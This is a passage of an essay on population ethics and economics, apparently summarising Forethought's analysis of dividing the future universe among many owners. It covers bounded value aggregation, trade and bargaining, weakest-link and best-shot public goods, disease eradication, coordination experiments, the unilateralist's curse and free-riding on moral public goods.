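To escape this, the ceiling has to be low and apply to the difference humanity makes. But people who value only the difference they make may have to prefer one option even though another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value. Philosophers call this a violation of stochastic dominance, and it is a serious objection to a view.

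### Counting goods and bads together or apart

Even with a low ceiling, how a view combines good things with bad ones matters a great deal. Let g be the amount of good in the world and b the amount of bad. *Joint aggregation* subtracts bad from good and then applies the ceiling, so the value is f(g − b). *Separate aggregation* applies a function to each and adds the results, so the value is f(g) + h(b), where h(b) is negative.

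Forethought compares 10 units of good and 1 of bad with 5 units of good and no bad. Suppose f(x) = x/(1 + |x|), which has a ceiling of 1 and a floor of −1, and suppose bads count the same way as goods.

| Outcome | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 good, 1 bad | f(9) = 0.90 | 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 |
| 5 good, 0 bad | f(5) = 0.83 | 0.83 |

Someone who aggregates jointly prefers the bigger, less perfect world, and someone who aggregates separately prefers the clean one.

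In a universe divided among many owners, separate aggregation does very badly. In the 30% example, good and bad things both reached their limits, and the total was about zero, or far below zero without a lower limit. A single careless owner can cause this. Suppose 1,000 owners have 10¹⁹ solar systems each, and 999 of them do nothing but good. If the last one devotes a billionth of its territory to bad things, that is still ten billion solar systems. The other owners can't compensate by building more, because by the formula above, their first 99 solar systems already brought the value of good things to 0.99.

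Any small owner can therefore produce enough good things to fully satisfy a view of this kind. But avoiding bad things requires nearly complete control of everyone's territory. People who hold this view are close to the position of those who want no suffering anywhere, even if they never thought of their values as all-or-nothing.

Joint aggregation can make a divided future look almost perfect, but small changes can greatly alter the result. In the earlier example, a group used 30% of the universe well and others filled 5% with suffering. These balanced when suffering had a weight of six. With joint aggregation and a low ceiling, the total is close to +1 if the weight is slightly below six and close to −1 if it is slightly above. Forethought calls this problem "scale tipping". In its own example, good things exactly balance a million galaxies of bad things. Adding a common-sense utopia around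 one star then makes the whole future mostly great, which is hard to believe.

Setting a floor on how much bad things can count also causes problems. If the world were already near the floor, someone who aggregates separately could accept any amount of further suffering in return for a little happiness. Forethought concludes that separate aggregation without a meaningful floor is perhaps the least implausible kind of bounded view, though it is also the kind that does worst when many independent owners divide the universe.

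*Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in the series, examines how each kind of view would fare if groups could trade. Forethought assumes that groups sometimes carry out threats against one another, using a small but meaningful fraction of all resources.

| Kind of view | Would the future be mostly great? |
|---|---|
| Bounded above, joint, bads not much weightier than goods | Likely |
| Bounded above, joint, bads much weightier | Unlikely |
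| Bounded above, separate | Unlikely; about zero at best, and probably negative without a comparable floor |
| Unbounded, bads not much weightier | Uncertain; unlikely if the view is linear and fits poorly with others |
| Unbounded, bads much weightier | Unlikely |

Forethought thinks that if people could prevent such threats, trade would fail to bring about a mostly-great future only on the linear views. This seems too optimistic about separate aggregation. Owners may also cause suffering through carelessness or because they want it, and one part in 10²² is enough to prevent a mostly-great future, so trade would have to reach practically every owner.

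### Hybrid goods and why linear groups gain little from them

Trade can help when two views are *resource-compatible*, meaning the same resources can satisfy both almost fully. Forethought's example is a group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom. They could build one society whose members are both blissful and wise, instead of two separate societies. A *hybrid good* like this may be worth much more to each group than half of the resources would be.

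If two groups with linear values each control half the universe and act alone, each gets 0.5 of its maximum value. If they instead devote the whole universe to a hybrid that each group considers a fraction h as good as the best possible use, each gets h. They gain only if h is above 0.5, and even a nearly perfect hybrid can at most double what they would get alone. With h = 0.1, each would get a fifth of what it could have got alone.

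Fat tails make a high h unlikely. If two groups' standards each favor a different, very particular arrangement of matter, a mixture of the two will probably be far from the best by either standard. With more participants, a lower h is enough for a gain. A hundred equal groups each start with only 0.01, so a hybrid with h = 0.05 would multiply everyone's result by five. But the hybrid would have to do that well by a hundred different standards. Forethought doubts that a hybrid nearly optimal for so many value systems would exist in most cases. It expects linear groups to gain much more by pooling resources for something that all of them value a little.

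Similar values don't necessarily make trade easier. If Annie and Bob both think worship is what matters but worship different gods, no act of worship will satisfy both. Either of them could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

Groups can also trade because they want different things from the universe. Some may want rocky planets in the habitable zone, value our solar system above distant galaxies, or be less patient or more averse to risk. Such differences can bring large gains from trade when at least one group's wants can be fully met. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a smaller group of utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy to the utilitarians. Two groups have much less to offer each other if both want unlimited raw matter and energy for different purposes.

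Many global-state values are more compatible with linear projects than this suggests. If avoiding suffering takes one part in 100,000 of the resources, somebody who wants to fill their galaxies with monuments can build 99.999% as many without causing any. Forethought makes a similar point about digital minds: even if most people care little about their welfare, a minority that does care could achieve a lot through bargaining, as long as improvements take few resources. No hybrid is possible, however, when the owner's goal is the suffering itself.

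### Whether wealth makes preferences linear

Dividing the universe should be fairly easy if most people remain satiable, but Forethought thinks they may not. One reason is that people with several kinds of preference spend each extra dollar on the one where they think it does the most good. As they get richer, this is increasingly the preference for which extra spending loses value most slowly.

Forethought represents this with a *quasilinear* utility function, U = f(x) + y, where x is spending with diminishing returns, such as on personal comforts, and y is spending with linear returns. If f(x) = 2,000√x, with x in dollars, the next dollar spent on comforts adds about 1,000/√x to utility. This is more than the 1 added by a dollar of linear spending until x reaches a million, so someone with a million dollars or less spends all of it on comforts. Someone with a billion spends a million on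 comforts and the other 99.9% on what they value linearly, even though those values would not have affected their spending if they had only a million.

People with linear values may also end up controlling more of the resources. They would trade guaranteed resources near Earth for a chance at much larger resources far away, and people whose values have diminishing returns should be glad to accept. Those who don't discount the future save more, so their wealth grows faster. Long reflection with superintelligent advisers might also convert others to linear views.

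Linear preferences need not be altruistic. A person could want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies just to own them. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital mind can buy faster hardware to experience more subjective time per calendar year, with nearly proportional returns until it nears the limits of the technology. Some people may want more galaxy-sized works of art than their rivals have, a preference that concerns other people's regions as well as their own. Forethought guesses that altruists will be only about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as among people in general.

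Today's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of that return. Forethought takes this as weak evidence that wealth doesn't make people much more altruistic, but adds that giving might be 20–50% of what billionaires spend rather than reinvest. Either way, the comparison is better evidence about altruism than about linearity, since someone who reinvests everything may simply want to own as much as possible.

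A more direct objection is that people seem to divide their spending in fixed proportions. When they learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than others, they very rarely move money from their own projects to charity. If someone devotes 5% of their income to a cause at every level of wealth, no single preference comes to dominate their spending as they get richer. Even a classical utilitarian might face diminishing returns in practice. If physics allowed some chance of creating infinite value, for example, a utilitarian would try the most promising methods first, so each further attempt would be less worthwhile. Forethought says it is "massively uncertain" about what people will want after superintelligence.

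### Bargaining before and after people are rich

If preferences are quasilinear, the date of a bargain can matter as much as the parties' values. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 101 units of resources. The first unit is worth 300 to Ana, because it pays for a long and healthy life, and each further unit is worth 1. Every unit is worth 1 to Ben. They use the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula that chooses the division that maximizes the product of their gains compared with having no agreement.

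If Ana and Ben both start with nothing and will get nothing if talks fail, the formula gives Ana 1 unit and Ben 100. Ana's unit is worth 300 to her, out of a possible 400, and Ben gets nearly everything. If Ana instead already has her first unit and will keep it whatever happens, each of the remaining 100 units is worth 1 to both of them, so the formula gives them 50 each. Ben now gets half as much, although nobody's values have changed.

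Someone with a linear value should therefore want to settle the division early, while others still have urgent wishes that take few resources to satisfy. Ana has the opposite incentive if she is confident of becoming rich anyway, because waiting leaves her with 350 instead of 300. Early bargains look most promising while people are still unsure whether they will be rich.

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* makes a related case for agreeing before an economic boom. Suppose two parties each hold half of all resources and value them by their base-10 logarithm. If the total grows by half, a party that keeps its half gains 0.18, and one that grabs 90% gains 0.43, more than twice as much. If the total grows a thousandfold, the gains are 3.00 and 3.26. Grabbing 90% then increases the gain by less than a tenth, so there is little reason to go to war over it.

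The article concedes that this depends on when people look at the choice. In a logarithmic model, raising a party's share from half to 90% adds the same amount of utility however large the total. This looks small only compared with the enormous gain both parties are about to make. Once they have made it, they may care about the difference again.

Great wealth does make bargaining much easier. As *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains, two people who both value a resource linearly can use it for side payments. But these payments don't add to the total, so if both people simply want more of the resource, one can gain a unit only if the other loses one.

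Ignorance can make early bargains easier too. Nobody yet knows what they would value after long reflection, so people may agree now to follow some widely accepted way of reflecting that they might refuse if they knew where it led. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* extends this idea, arguing that a utilitarian should have been willing to trade influence in universes with few resources for influence in universes with many. If our universe is one of the poorer ones, it might be rational to act as if one had made that trade and leave more of this universe to other values. The post grants that a utilitarian may not accept the argument.

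Early bargains also have to last. Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both do well than to prevent one side from trampling the other later. Ana will be tempted to break her bargain once she has her unit, because the 100 units she gave up are now worth as much to her as to Ben. Forethought hopes that superintelligence will make iron-clad contracts possible, but the parties would need them before becoming rich, and the technology to enforce them may arrive only with the wealth.

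## Goods that depend on the worst contributor, the best contributor or the sum

A bargain that nearly every owner keeps can largely satisfy an additive value and still leave an all-or-nothing one unsatisfied. Economists study a similar difference in public goods, such as flood defences, which benefit everyone in a community no matter who pays for them.

### Sum, minimum and maximum

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) added two other rules. Let gᵢ be person i's contribution and G the amount of the good that everyone gets.

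- Summation: G = g₁ + … + gₙ
- Weakest-link: G = min(g₁, …, gₙ)
- Best-shot: G = max(g₁, …, gₙ)

If three people contribute 2, 5 and 9, everyone gets 16 under summation, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 9 under the best-shot rule.

Hirshleifer illustrates the weakest-link rule with Anarchia, a low-lying island where each citizen decides how high a dike to build along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods the whole island, so nobody gains by building higher than the least careful neighbour. The best-shot rule applies when one success is enough for everybody. Hirshleifer finds that voluntary contributions fall short by less under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and by more under the best-shot rule, where people can wait for somebody else to act.

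Many goods fall between these rules. In a later note, Hirshleifer ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, gives each a weight and adds the weighted amounts. If all the weights are 1, the result is the sum. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the others have 0, the result is the smallest contribution, as in the weakest-link rule. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, contributions of 2, 5 and 9 give 6.75, and an extra unit from the smallest contributor adds four times as much as one from the largest. Economists call goods like this *weaker-link*, and those that depend mainly on the larger contributions *better-shot*. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) finds both kinds common in problems that cross borders, such as dike building and atmospheric monitoring.

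There are also *threshold goods*, which people get in full if contributions reach a certain level and otherwise not at all. The level may apply to the total, as when a village needs a fixed sum to build a bridge, or to each person separately.

Brooks objects in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that Anarchia doesn't fit the weakest-link rule. A cautious owner can build a dike around all of their land, including the side facing the neighbours, and stay dry whatever anyone else does. This costs more, since the owner has to pay for an inland stretch as well as the coast. Brooks is right about owners who want only to keep their own land dry. But someone who wants nobody's land to flood gains nothing from an inland dike, so for them Anarchia is a weakest-link case.

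### How wording changes the rule

Values about the whole world follow the same rules. Let cᵢ be 1 if region i meets some condition and 0 if it doesn't. An all-or-nothing value is then min(c₁, …, cₙ), a value that needs only one instance is max(c₁, …, cₙ), and an additive value is a sum over regions. The table shows how a small change to a wish can move it from one rule to another, and what a group with 30 of 100 equal regions can secure alone.

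| Wish | Rule | What 30 regions secure |
|---|---|---|
| No suffering anywhere | Weakest-link | Nothing, if any other region fails |
| As little suffering as possible | Sum | No suffering in 30 regions |
| Suffering in at most five regions | Threshold | 30 of the 95 clean regions needed |
| A region free of suffering somewhere | Best-shot | Everything |
| This art survives somewhere | Best-shot | Everything |
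| This art survives in as many regions as possible | Sum | 30 surviving copies |
| Nobody anywhere destroys a copy of this art | Weakest-link | Nothing, if anyone else destroys one |

People who say they want an end to torture have probably not chosen among these versions. One way to find out what they mean is to ask whether torture on one planet would be much better than torture on a thousand. Someone who says yes doesn't hold a pure weakest-link value, even if they would describe their goal as "no torture anywhere". They may hold an additive value, or a weaker-link value that gives most weight to the worst regions, and they can do a lot for either with their share.

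A weakest-link good for one group can be a best-shot good for its opponents. If one group wants no suffering anywhere and a group of sadists just wants some suffering to exist, the sadists need only one region, while their opponents need every region. Even if the two groups are equally large and perfectly copy each other's ways of gaining resources, the sadists will find their goal far easier to achieve.

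### A hundred groups and a thousand

Even without sadists, a weakest-link good is hard to secure when there are many groups. If N groups each independently comply with a rule with probability p, all of them comply with probability pᴺ. If each instead independently supplies a best-shot good with probability q, at least one does so with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

| | 10 groups | 100 groups | 1,000 groups |
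|---|---|---|---|
| All comply (p = 0.99) | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| Expected fraction that complies (p = 0.99) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| At least 98% comply (p = 0.99) | 0.90 | 0.92 | over 0.99 |
| At least one supplies the good (q = 0.01) | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.99996 |

If each of a thousand groups is 99% likely to comply, it is very unlikely that all of them will. For a 90% chance that all comply, each group's chance of failing must be below about 1 in 9,500. Someone with an additive value doesn't have this problem, because the expected fraction that complies is 99% however many groups there are. If they can tolerate failures in 2% of groups, having more groups helps, because the actual fraction is then more likely to be close to 99%. More groups would hurt if they needed 99.5% to comply, because that is above the expected fraction.

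Suppose one group controls some of the 100 regions and can guarantee their compliance. If it has 30 regions, the chance that all 100 comply rises from 0.37 to 0.49, and if it has 90, the chance is 0.90. A larger share therefore helps someone with a weakest-link value as long as the other owners usually comply, but not if even one of them is certain to refuse.

These figures depend heavily on the groups deciding independently. If the 100 groups form ten blocs whose members always act alike, there are only ten separate decisions. The chance that everyone complies rises to 0.90, and the chance that anyone supplies the best-shot good falls from 0.63 to 0.10. People who want something to survive somewhere should therefore hope that groups think differently, while people who want something never to happen should hope that groups are alike in refraining from it.

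Uncertainty about a fact that affects everyone also creates correlation. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a widely used method of preventing suffering always works, and a 10% chance that it fails in one region out of ten. If we don't know which is true, each region has a 99% chance of success, as before. But the chance that all regions succeed is about 90%, whether there are 100 of them or 1,000. Multiplying 0.99 by itself a thousand times gives the right answer only if the 1% chance of failure is independent in each region, rather than the result of uncertainty about something they share.

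As settlement spreads, the number of groups may grow enormously. If each of the 20 billion galaxies within reach had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of failure, there would be 20 failures on average, and the chance of no failures would be about two in a billion. For universal compliance to remain likely as the number of groups, N, grows, each group's chance of failure has to fall faster than 1/N. If each group's chance is exactly 1/N, there is one failure on average, and the chance of no failures stays near 0.37 however large N gets. More time has the same effect as more groups, since 100 groups that each have an independent 1% chance of failing every century have 1,000 chances to fail in a thousand years.

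Settlement might not make groups independent, though. Settlers might all carry the same laws and designs, which would keep their behaviour correlated even after they lost contact. This would be good for a weakest-link value unless the shared design had a flaw, which would be disastrous. If settlers instead chose their own laws and designs, each new settlement would make a best-shot value safer and a weakest-link value less safe.

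### Eradicating a disease

People have deliberately supplied at least one weakest-link good for the whole world, the eradication of smallpox. In *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a commentary for the research institute Resources for the Future, the economist Scott Barrett sorts global problems by Hirshleifer's rules. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot good, because a single country could do it and would have every reason to. Limiting climate change depends on the sum of all countries' emissions. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, because the disease could spread again from any country where it survived. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Barrett thinks smallpox would still exist if health workers had not isolated that patient and vaccinated the people he had met.

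The independence calculation would have understated the chance of this, since countries could see where the disease remained and send help there. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) explains that some countries could not eliminate smallpox on their own, so success depended on help from others. Money was hard to find even though the benefits to the world were more than 400 times the costs, and Barrett concludes that success was not inevitable. In a theoretical model in *Global Disease Eradication* (Barrett 2003), coordination among countries is not always enough even when the benefits of eradication exceed the costs, and eradication generally requires strong international institutions.

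Other eradication campaigns have been abandoned or delayed. According to *Polio health economics*, the World Health Assembly, in which the world's governments set health policy, gave up on eradicating malaria in 1969. It resolved in 1988 to eradicate polio by 2000, and in 1991 to eradicate guinea worm, a parasite, by 1995. *Elimination and eradication goals for communicable diseases*, a systematic review from 2023, gives later target dates of 2026 for polio and 2030 for guinea worm. Of the 27 conditions it covers, only smallpox had been eradicated.

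The last few cases are also the most expensive. Only 25 people were reported to have guinea worm in 2016. *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game* (Fitzpatrick, Sankara and colleagues, 2017) notes that the cost per case was higher that year than ever before. Leaving aside the savings once the programme can close, someone who wants as little disease as possible might do more good by spending that money elsewhere, but someone who wants guinea worm gone from the world can't achieve that without dealing with those 25 cases.

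A disease can also return from abroad to countries that have eliminated it. Mongolia and Cambodia both lost their measles elimination status because of large outbreaks that began with imported cases. *Challenges for Sustaining Measles Elimination* argues that successful countries remain exposed when countries work separately, and calls for a global eradication goal.

Smallpox eradication had two advantages that efforts to satisfy a universal value may lack. First, nobody was trying to preserve smallpox, so richer countries could help the weakest contributors with vaccine and money. A group trying to end suffering in another group's region can give similar help if the owner is careless or poor, but this won't work if the owner wants the suffering. Second, smallpox could not start again by itself once the last chain of infection had ended. People can create new suffering at any time, so a rule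 against it has to hold in every region for as long as anyone lives there.

### What people do in weakest-link games

Laboratory experiments can show whether people supply a weakest-link good when all of them want it. In the best-known, by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, students chose an effort from 1 to 7 without being able to talk. In dollars, each earned

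0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

If everyone chooses 7, each earns $1.30, the best possible result for all of them, and nobody can gain by choosing anything else. But a person who chooses 7 earns only $0.10 if anyone else chooses 1, while choosing 1 always earns $0.70.

The results appear in Crawford (1991), *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*.

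| Group and conditions | Result |
|---|---|
| 14 to 16 people | 72% choose the lowest effort within ten rounds |
| The same groups, playing again later | 84% choose the lowest effort within five rounds |
| 14 to 16 people, effort costs nothing | 96% choose the highest effort by the fifth round |
| Pairs that stay together | 90% choose the highest effort within seven rounds |
| Pairs that change every round | No clear trend |

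Large groups failed in these games because players were uncertain what the others would do, even though nobody had anything to gain from another person's failure. Suppose each of the other players chooses either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 then pays better than choosing 1 only if there is more than a 50% chance that all the others choose 7. With one partner, that partner only has to be slightly more likely than not to choose 7. In a group of 15, each of the other 14 has to be about 95% likely to do so. People who doubt that everybody is this reliable will sensibly choose 1, which makes their doubts self-fulfilling.

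The rule for combining efforts also affected the outcome. In a related experiment that Crawford describes, payoffs depended on the median effort of a group of nine instead of the minimum. The groups stayed near their starting median instead of falling to the lowest effort, because one person's low choice no longer set the level for the whole group.

The condition in which effort cost nothing may be closest to a future where preventing suffering takes one part in 100,000 of a region's resources. Nearly everyone in that condition chose 7, which is good enough only if the value is additive. Because 4% of people chose a lower number, at least one group must still have missed the best outcome.

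Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, compared all three of Hirshleifer's rules. Theory predicts that people will leave the work to others least often under the weakest-link rule and most often under the best-shot rule. Players' behaviour strongly confirmed this when they moved in turn and partly confirmed it when they moved at the same time. Sheremeta's (2011) later experiment on contests between groups, *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups*, also found almost no free-riding under the weakest-link rule. Under the best-shot rule, players with less to gain left most of the effort to those with more to gain.

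Harrison and Hirshleifer's games had only two players, which may explain why their results differ from the collapse in van Huyck and colleagues' large groups. *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt, 2013) reports that groups of two or three usually do well and groups of four or more usually fail. Cartwright and colleagues let one member of a four-person group choose first, in public, to set an example. This raised efforts in some groups, but most still did badly. A large group in a weakest-link game may get nothing done even though no member can profit by letting others do the work.

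The experiment in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) added a threshold. Students in Vienna played in groups of ten, and each could contribute up to 20 tokens. Contributing 15 tokens cost a student €3.50, and everybody lost €15 if the group missed its target. In the weakest-link version, every member had to reach the target, which was either 15 tokens or a random number the students didn't know. In the summation version, the group's total had to reach ten times that target. Before making the choices shown in the table, the students could announce how much they intended to contribute, but the announcements weren't binding.

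| Target per person | Weakest-link: average chance of success | Summation: average chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 15 | 90% | 60% |
| Unknown, between 14 and 16 | 46% | 74% |
| Unknown, between 10 and 20 | 15% | 50% |

With a known target, the weakest-link groups did better than the summation groups, since everyone could see what they had to do and that nobody else could do it for them. Without announcements, however, only 30% of them succeeded. When the target could be anything from 10 to 20, the average contribution hardly changed, but 5% of the students gave nothing. If each of ten people independently has a 5% chance of giving nothing, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. In the experiment, 40% of the groups had a member who gave too little for the group to have any chance of success. In the summation groups, other members could make up for such people. Those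 groups' results differed little between known and unknown targets, but earlier experiments had found a steep drop, so the effect of an unknown target on summation groups is unsettled.

A clear rule such as "never build this kind of machine" may therefore be much easier for many groups to keep than "take enough care to prevent suffering", especially if they don't know which minds can suffer or how much care is enough. Ways of making groups more cooperative also need checking. One experiment suggested that people coordinate well if they first solve a problem together in an online chat, which strengthens their sense of belonging to a group. The result failed to replicate, and *Best practices in replication* investigates why.

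These experiments were all short and used small sums of money, and no weakest-link group had more than 16 members. The experiments are better evidence about which rules make cooperation fragile than about how often whole civilisations would succeed.

### When one mistaken group acts for everyone

A group may defeat a weakest-link value by mistake even if its members agree about values and do what they think is best. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider cases where each of several agents can take an action that affects everyone. In one of their examples, any of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and goes ahead.

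In their model, the action has a true value V, the same for everyone. Each of N agents estimates this value with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If V is negative and p is the probability that one agent mistakenly thinks it positive, then the probability that somebody acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. This is the best-shot formula applied to a harm instead of a good. Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so that p is about 16%. The chance that at least one agent makes the mistake is then about 50% with four agents, 58% with five and 97% with twenty. This happens even though none of the agents is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic agent decides whether the action happens, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

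The same thing happens in reverse when a result requires everyone to act, so that any one agent can prevent it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse god Baldr, whom the underworld would have released if everything in the world had wept for him, but one giantess did not. Vetoes in the United Nations Security Council can work the same way when a member sincerely misjudges a resolution.

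Suppose a thousand civilisations all want no suffering anywhere, and each considers running a vast simulation that would be very useful but might contain minds in pain. If it would contain them, only one civilisation has to judge wrongly and run it for the suffering to occur. Sharing the value does not remove this risk, so the probability p of compliance must account for honest mistakes as well as bad intentions. The curse can also affect those who try to protect the value. Among many groups considering whether to intervene in a neighbour's region, the one most convinced that it has found suffering there is the most likely to act, and it may be wrong.

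Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, which tells well-meaning agents to act alone less often, by enough to cancel the bias. Agents can do this in several ways:

- They can share what they know before deciding, though this takes time and may not produce agreement.
- Each can ask what the action is probably worth, given that everyone else has decided against it. If the true value and the errors both follow a standard normal distribution, two agents should act only on estimates above 0.54, and four only on estimates above 1.
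- They can vote and abide by the result. With five agents and a true value of −1, a majority wrongly favours the action only about 3% of the time, compared with the 58% chance that at least one of them would have taken it alone.

Distant civilisations might be unable to vote or share information, but they could raise their thresholds for acting if they had some idea how many others faced the same choice. The principle does not protect against agents who want the harm to happen.

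The main objection is that, historically, acting alone has mostly been good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents who acted against the opinion of their time. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, bases the objection on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse partly offset the discouragement.

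How much this history should reassure someone depends on which rule their value follows. Someone with an additive value can reasonably accept some harmful mistakes for the good that dissidents do, particularly if others can quickly undo the mistakes. If someone holds the strict value that there never be suffering anywhere, a single mistake that causes suffering defeats it, however quickly others correct the mistake.

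## Free-riding among groups that share a universal value

A universal value can go unfulfilled even when every group holds it and understands it correctly. Each group may care enough to want everyone to contribute, but too little to contribute alone. In the weakest-link games, nobody could gain by leaving the work to others. But people can gain this way when the amount of a good depends on the sum of their contributions. Economists call this *free-riding*.

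Public goods invite free-riding because one person's use leaves just as much for everybody else, and nobody can shut others out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives these two properties as the usual definition. National defence is the standard example. A *moral public good* is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it and whether or not they benefit from it. Forethought notes that it is harder to charge for than many other public goods. Harbours may once have paid for lighthouses out of their fees, since only ships that came in and paid got the full benefit. But someone who wants suffering in a distant galaxy to end gets their wish when it ends, even if they paid nothing.

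### A kingdom where every noble wants a tax

Christiano, from whom Forethought takes the term, imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble has the income of 10,000 peasants, so the nobles together receive about 90% of all income. Welfare is the logarithm of income, which means an extra coin adds 10,000 times as much to a peasant's welfare as to a noble's. Each noble cares as much about their own welfare as about that of all the peasants combined, so one peasant's welfare counts a millionth as much to them as their own.

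Suppose a peasant's income is one coin. A noble who keeps a coin gains 1/10,000 in welfare. Giving it to a peasant adds about 1 to the peasant's welfare, which is worth 1/1,000,000 to the noble. The noble therefore values keeping the coin 100 times as much as giving it away.

Now suppose the king takes one coin from every noble. Each noble still loses 1/10,000, but the peasants receive 1,000 coins, which is worth 1/1,000 to each noble. Every noble gains ten times what they lose from the tax, though none would have given the coin voluntarily.

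| Tax on nobles | A noble's income | A peasant's income | Value to a noble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 1 | 9.21 |
| 45% | 5,500 | 5.5 | 10.32 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 10 | 9.21 |

The nobles' favourite tax rate is 45%, which makes the two classes' total incomes equal. In *Moral public goods example*, IssaRice calculates the highest tax a noble would accept over no tax, which is 90% here. In general it is 2 − 1/f, where f is the nobles' share of all wealth. If they hold half or less, they want no tax.

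The same result holds over a wide range of concern for the peasants. The nobles would still favour some tax if they cared only a little over a tenth as much as assumed here, and they would still give nothing voluntarily if they cared almost 100 times as much. These limits differ by a factor of 1,000, which is the number of nobles. When more people share the cost, there is a wider range in which everyone votes for a tax and no one gives.

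Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Friedman was distressed by poverty and benefited equally from its relief whoever paid. People might all be willing to contribute, he wrote, "provided everyone else did". He thought public pressure could get everyone to contribute in small communities, but much less easily in large, impersonal ones. Christiano was arguing against Friedman's son David, who holds that if almost everyone wants the hungry to be fed, some kind person will feed them without the need for a politician. In the kingdom, every noble wants the peasants to have more, but none gives them anything.

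### When givers offset one another

Groups that contribute can still give far less in total than they would all like. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) analyses this case, including how much the distribution of wealth matters.

Suppose two groups have 120 units of resources between them. Each values the outcome at x × G, where x is what it spends on itself and G is what both groups together spend on a shared aim. Moving one more unit from x to G lowers this value by about G and raises it by about x, so a group stops giving when x equals G.

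| Resources | Gifts | Total for the shared aim |
|---|---|---|
| 70 and 50 | 30 and 10 | 40 |
| 62 and 58 | 22 and 18 | 40 |
| 100 and 20 | 50 and 0 | 50 |

In the second row, the richer group has lost 8 units to the poorer one. The richer group gives 8 less and the poorer group gives 8 more, so the total stays at 40, and each group still spends 40 on itself. This illustrates the *neutrality result*, which says that moving wealth among people who all contribute changes neither the total nor anyone's private spending, if nobody loses more than they were giving. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, prove a version of it and explain that it holds for a wide range of preferences.

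For groups like these, keeping one's share matters surprisingly little. The richer group could lose 8 of its 70 units to the other group and be just as well off. But however they divide the resources within this range, both groups give too little to the shared aim. If each spent 30 units on itself and together they put 60 towards the shared aim, both would value the outcome at 1,800 instead of 1,600.

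The shortfall grows with the number of groups. When n equal groups that all hold the value divide the same 120 units, they voluntarily give a total of 120/(n + 1) to the aim. One group would give 60, two would give a combined 40, and a hundred would give a combined 1.2 or so.

A government can't close this gap with a small tax. If it takes 10 units from each of the original two groups and spends them on the shared aim, each group gives 10 less and the total remains 40, an effect economists call *crowding out*. A tax raises the total only when it takes more from a group than it would have given voluntarily. Taking 40 from the richer group and 20 from the poorer would bring the total to 60 and leave both better off.

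Another surprising result of the model is that greater equality can reduce giving (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007, *Twenty surprising years of BBV*). In the table, this happens if the groups start with 100 and 20 and end with 70 and 50. Faias and colleagues describe the opposite case, where two people who give nothing each hand a dollar to a third who does give. If the third person then gives enough more, all three are better off, even though two of them have less money.

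### The pleasure of giving

*Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (Andreoni 1990) is the main reply to the neutrality result. People in the model above care only about the total amount given. Andreoni explains that in a large economy, the fraction of people who contribute would then shrink towards zero, so the model can't describe a charity like the American Red Cross. Most American households give to charity, and *Charitable Giving* (Andreoni and Payne 2013) puts average giving at nearly 2% of income.

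Andreoni's explanation is that people also enjoy giving itself, which he calls a *warm glow*. A person's utility then depends on their private spending x, the total G and their own gift g. Someone else's gift is no longer a perfect substitute for one's own, so government spending only partly displaces private gifts. Moving wealth from less altruistic to more altruistic people now raises the total.

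Several experiments that Andreoni and Payne review support this. In one, every dollar a person gave to charity reduced the experimenter's donation by a dollar, so the charity received the same amount either way, but 57% of people still gave. In another, a charity was sure to receive £15, and people worked harder when their effort increased the share of the £15 that counted as their own gift. In a third, which measured brain activity while money went to charity, people showed more pleasure when they had chosen the donation than when it was compulsory, but they also preferred larger compulsory donations to smaller ones.

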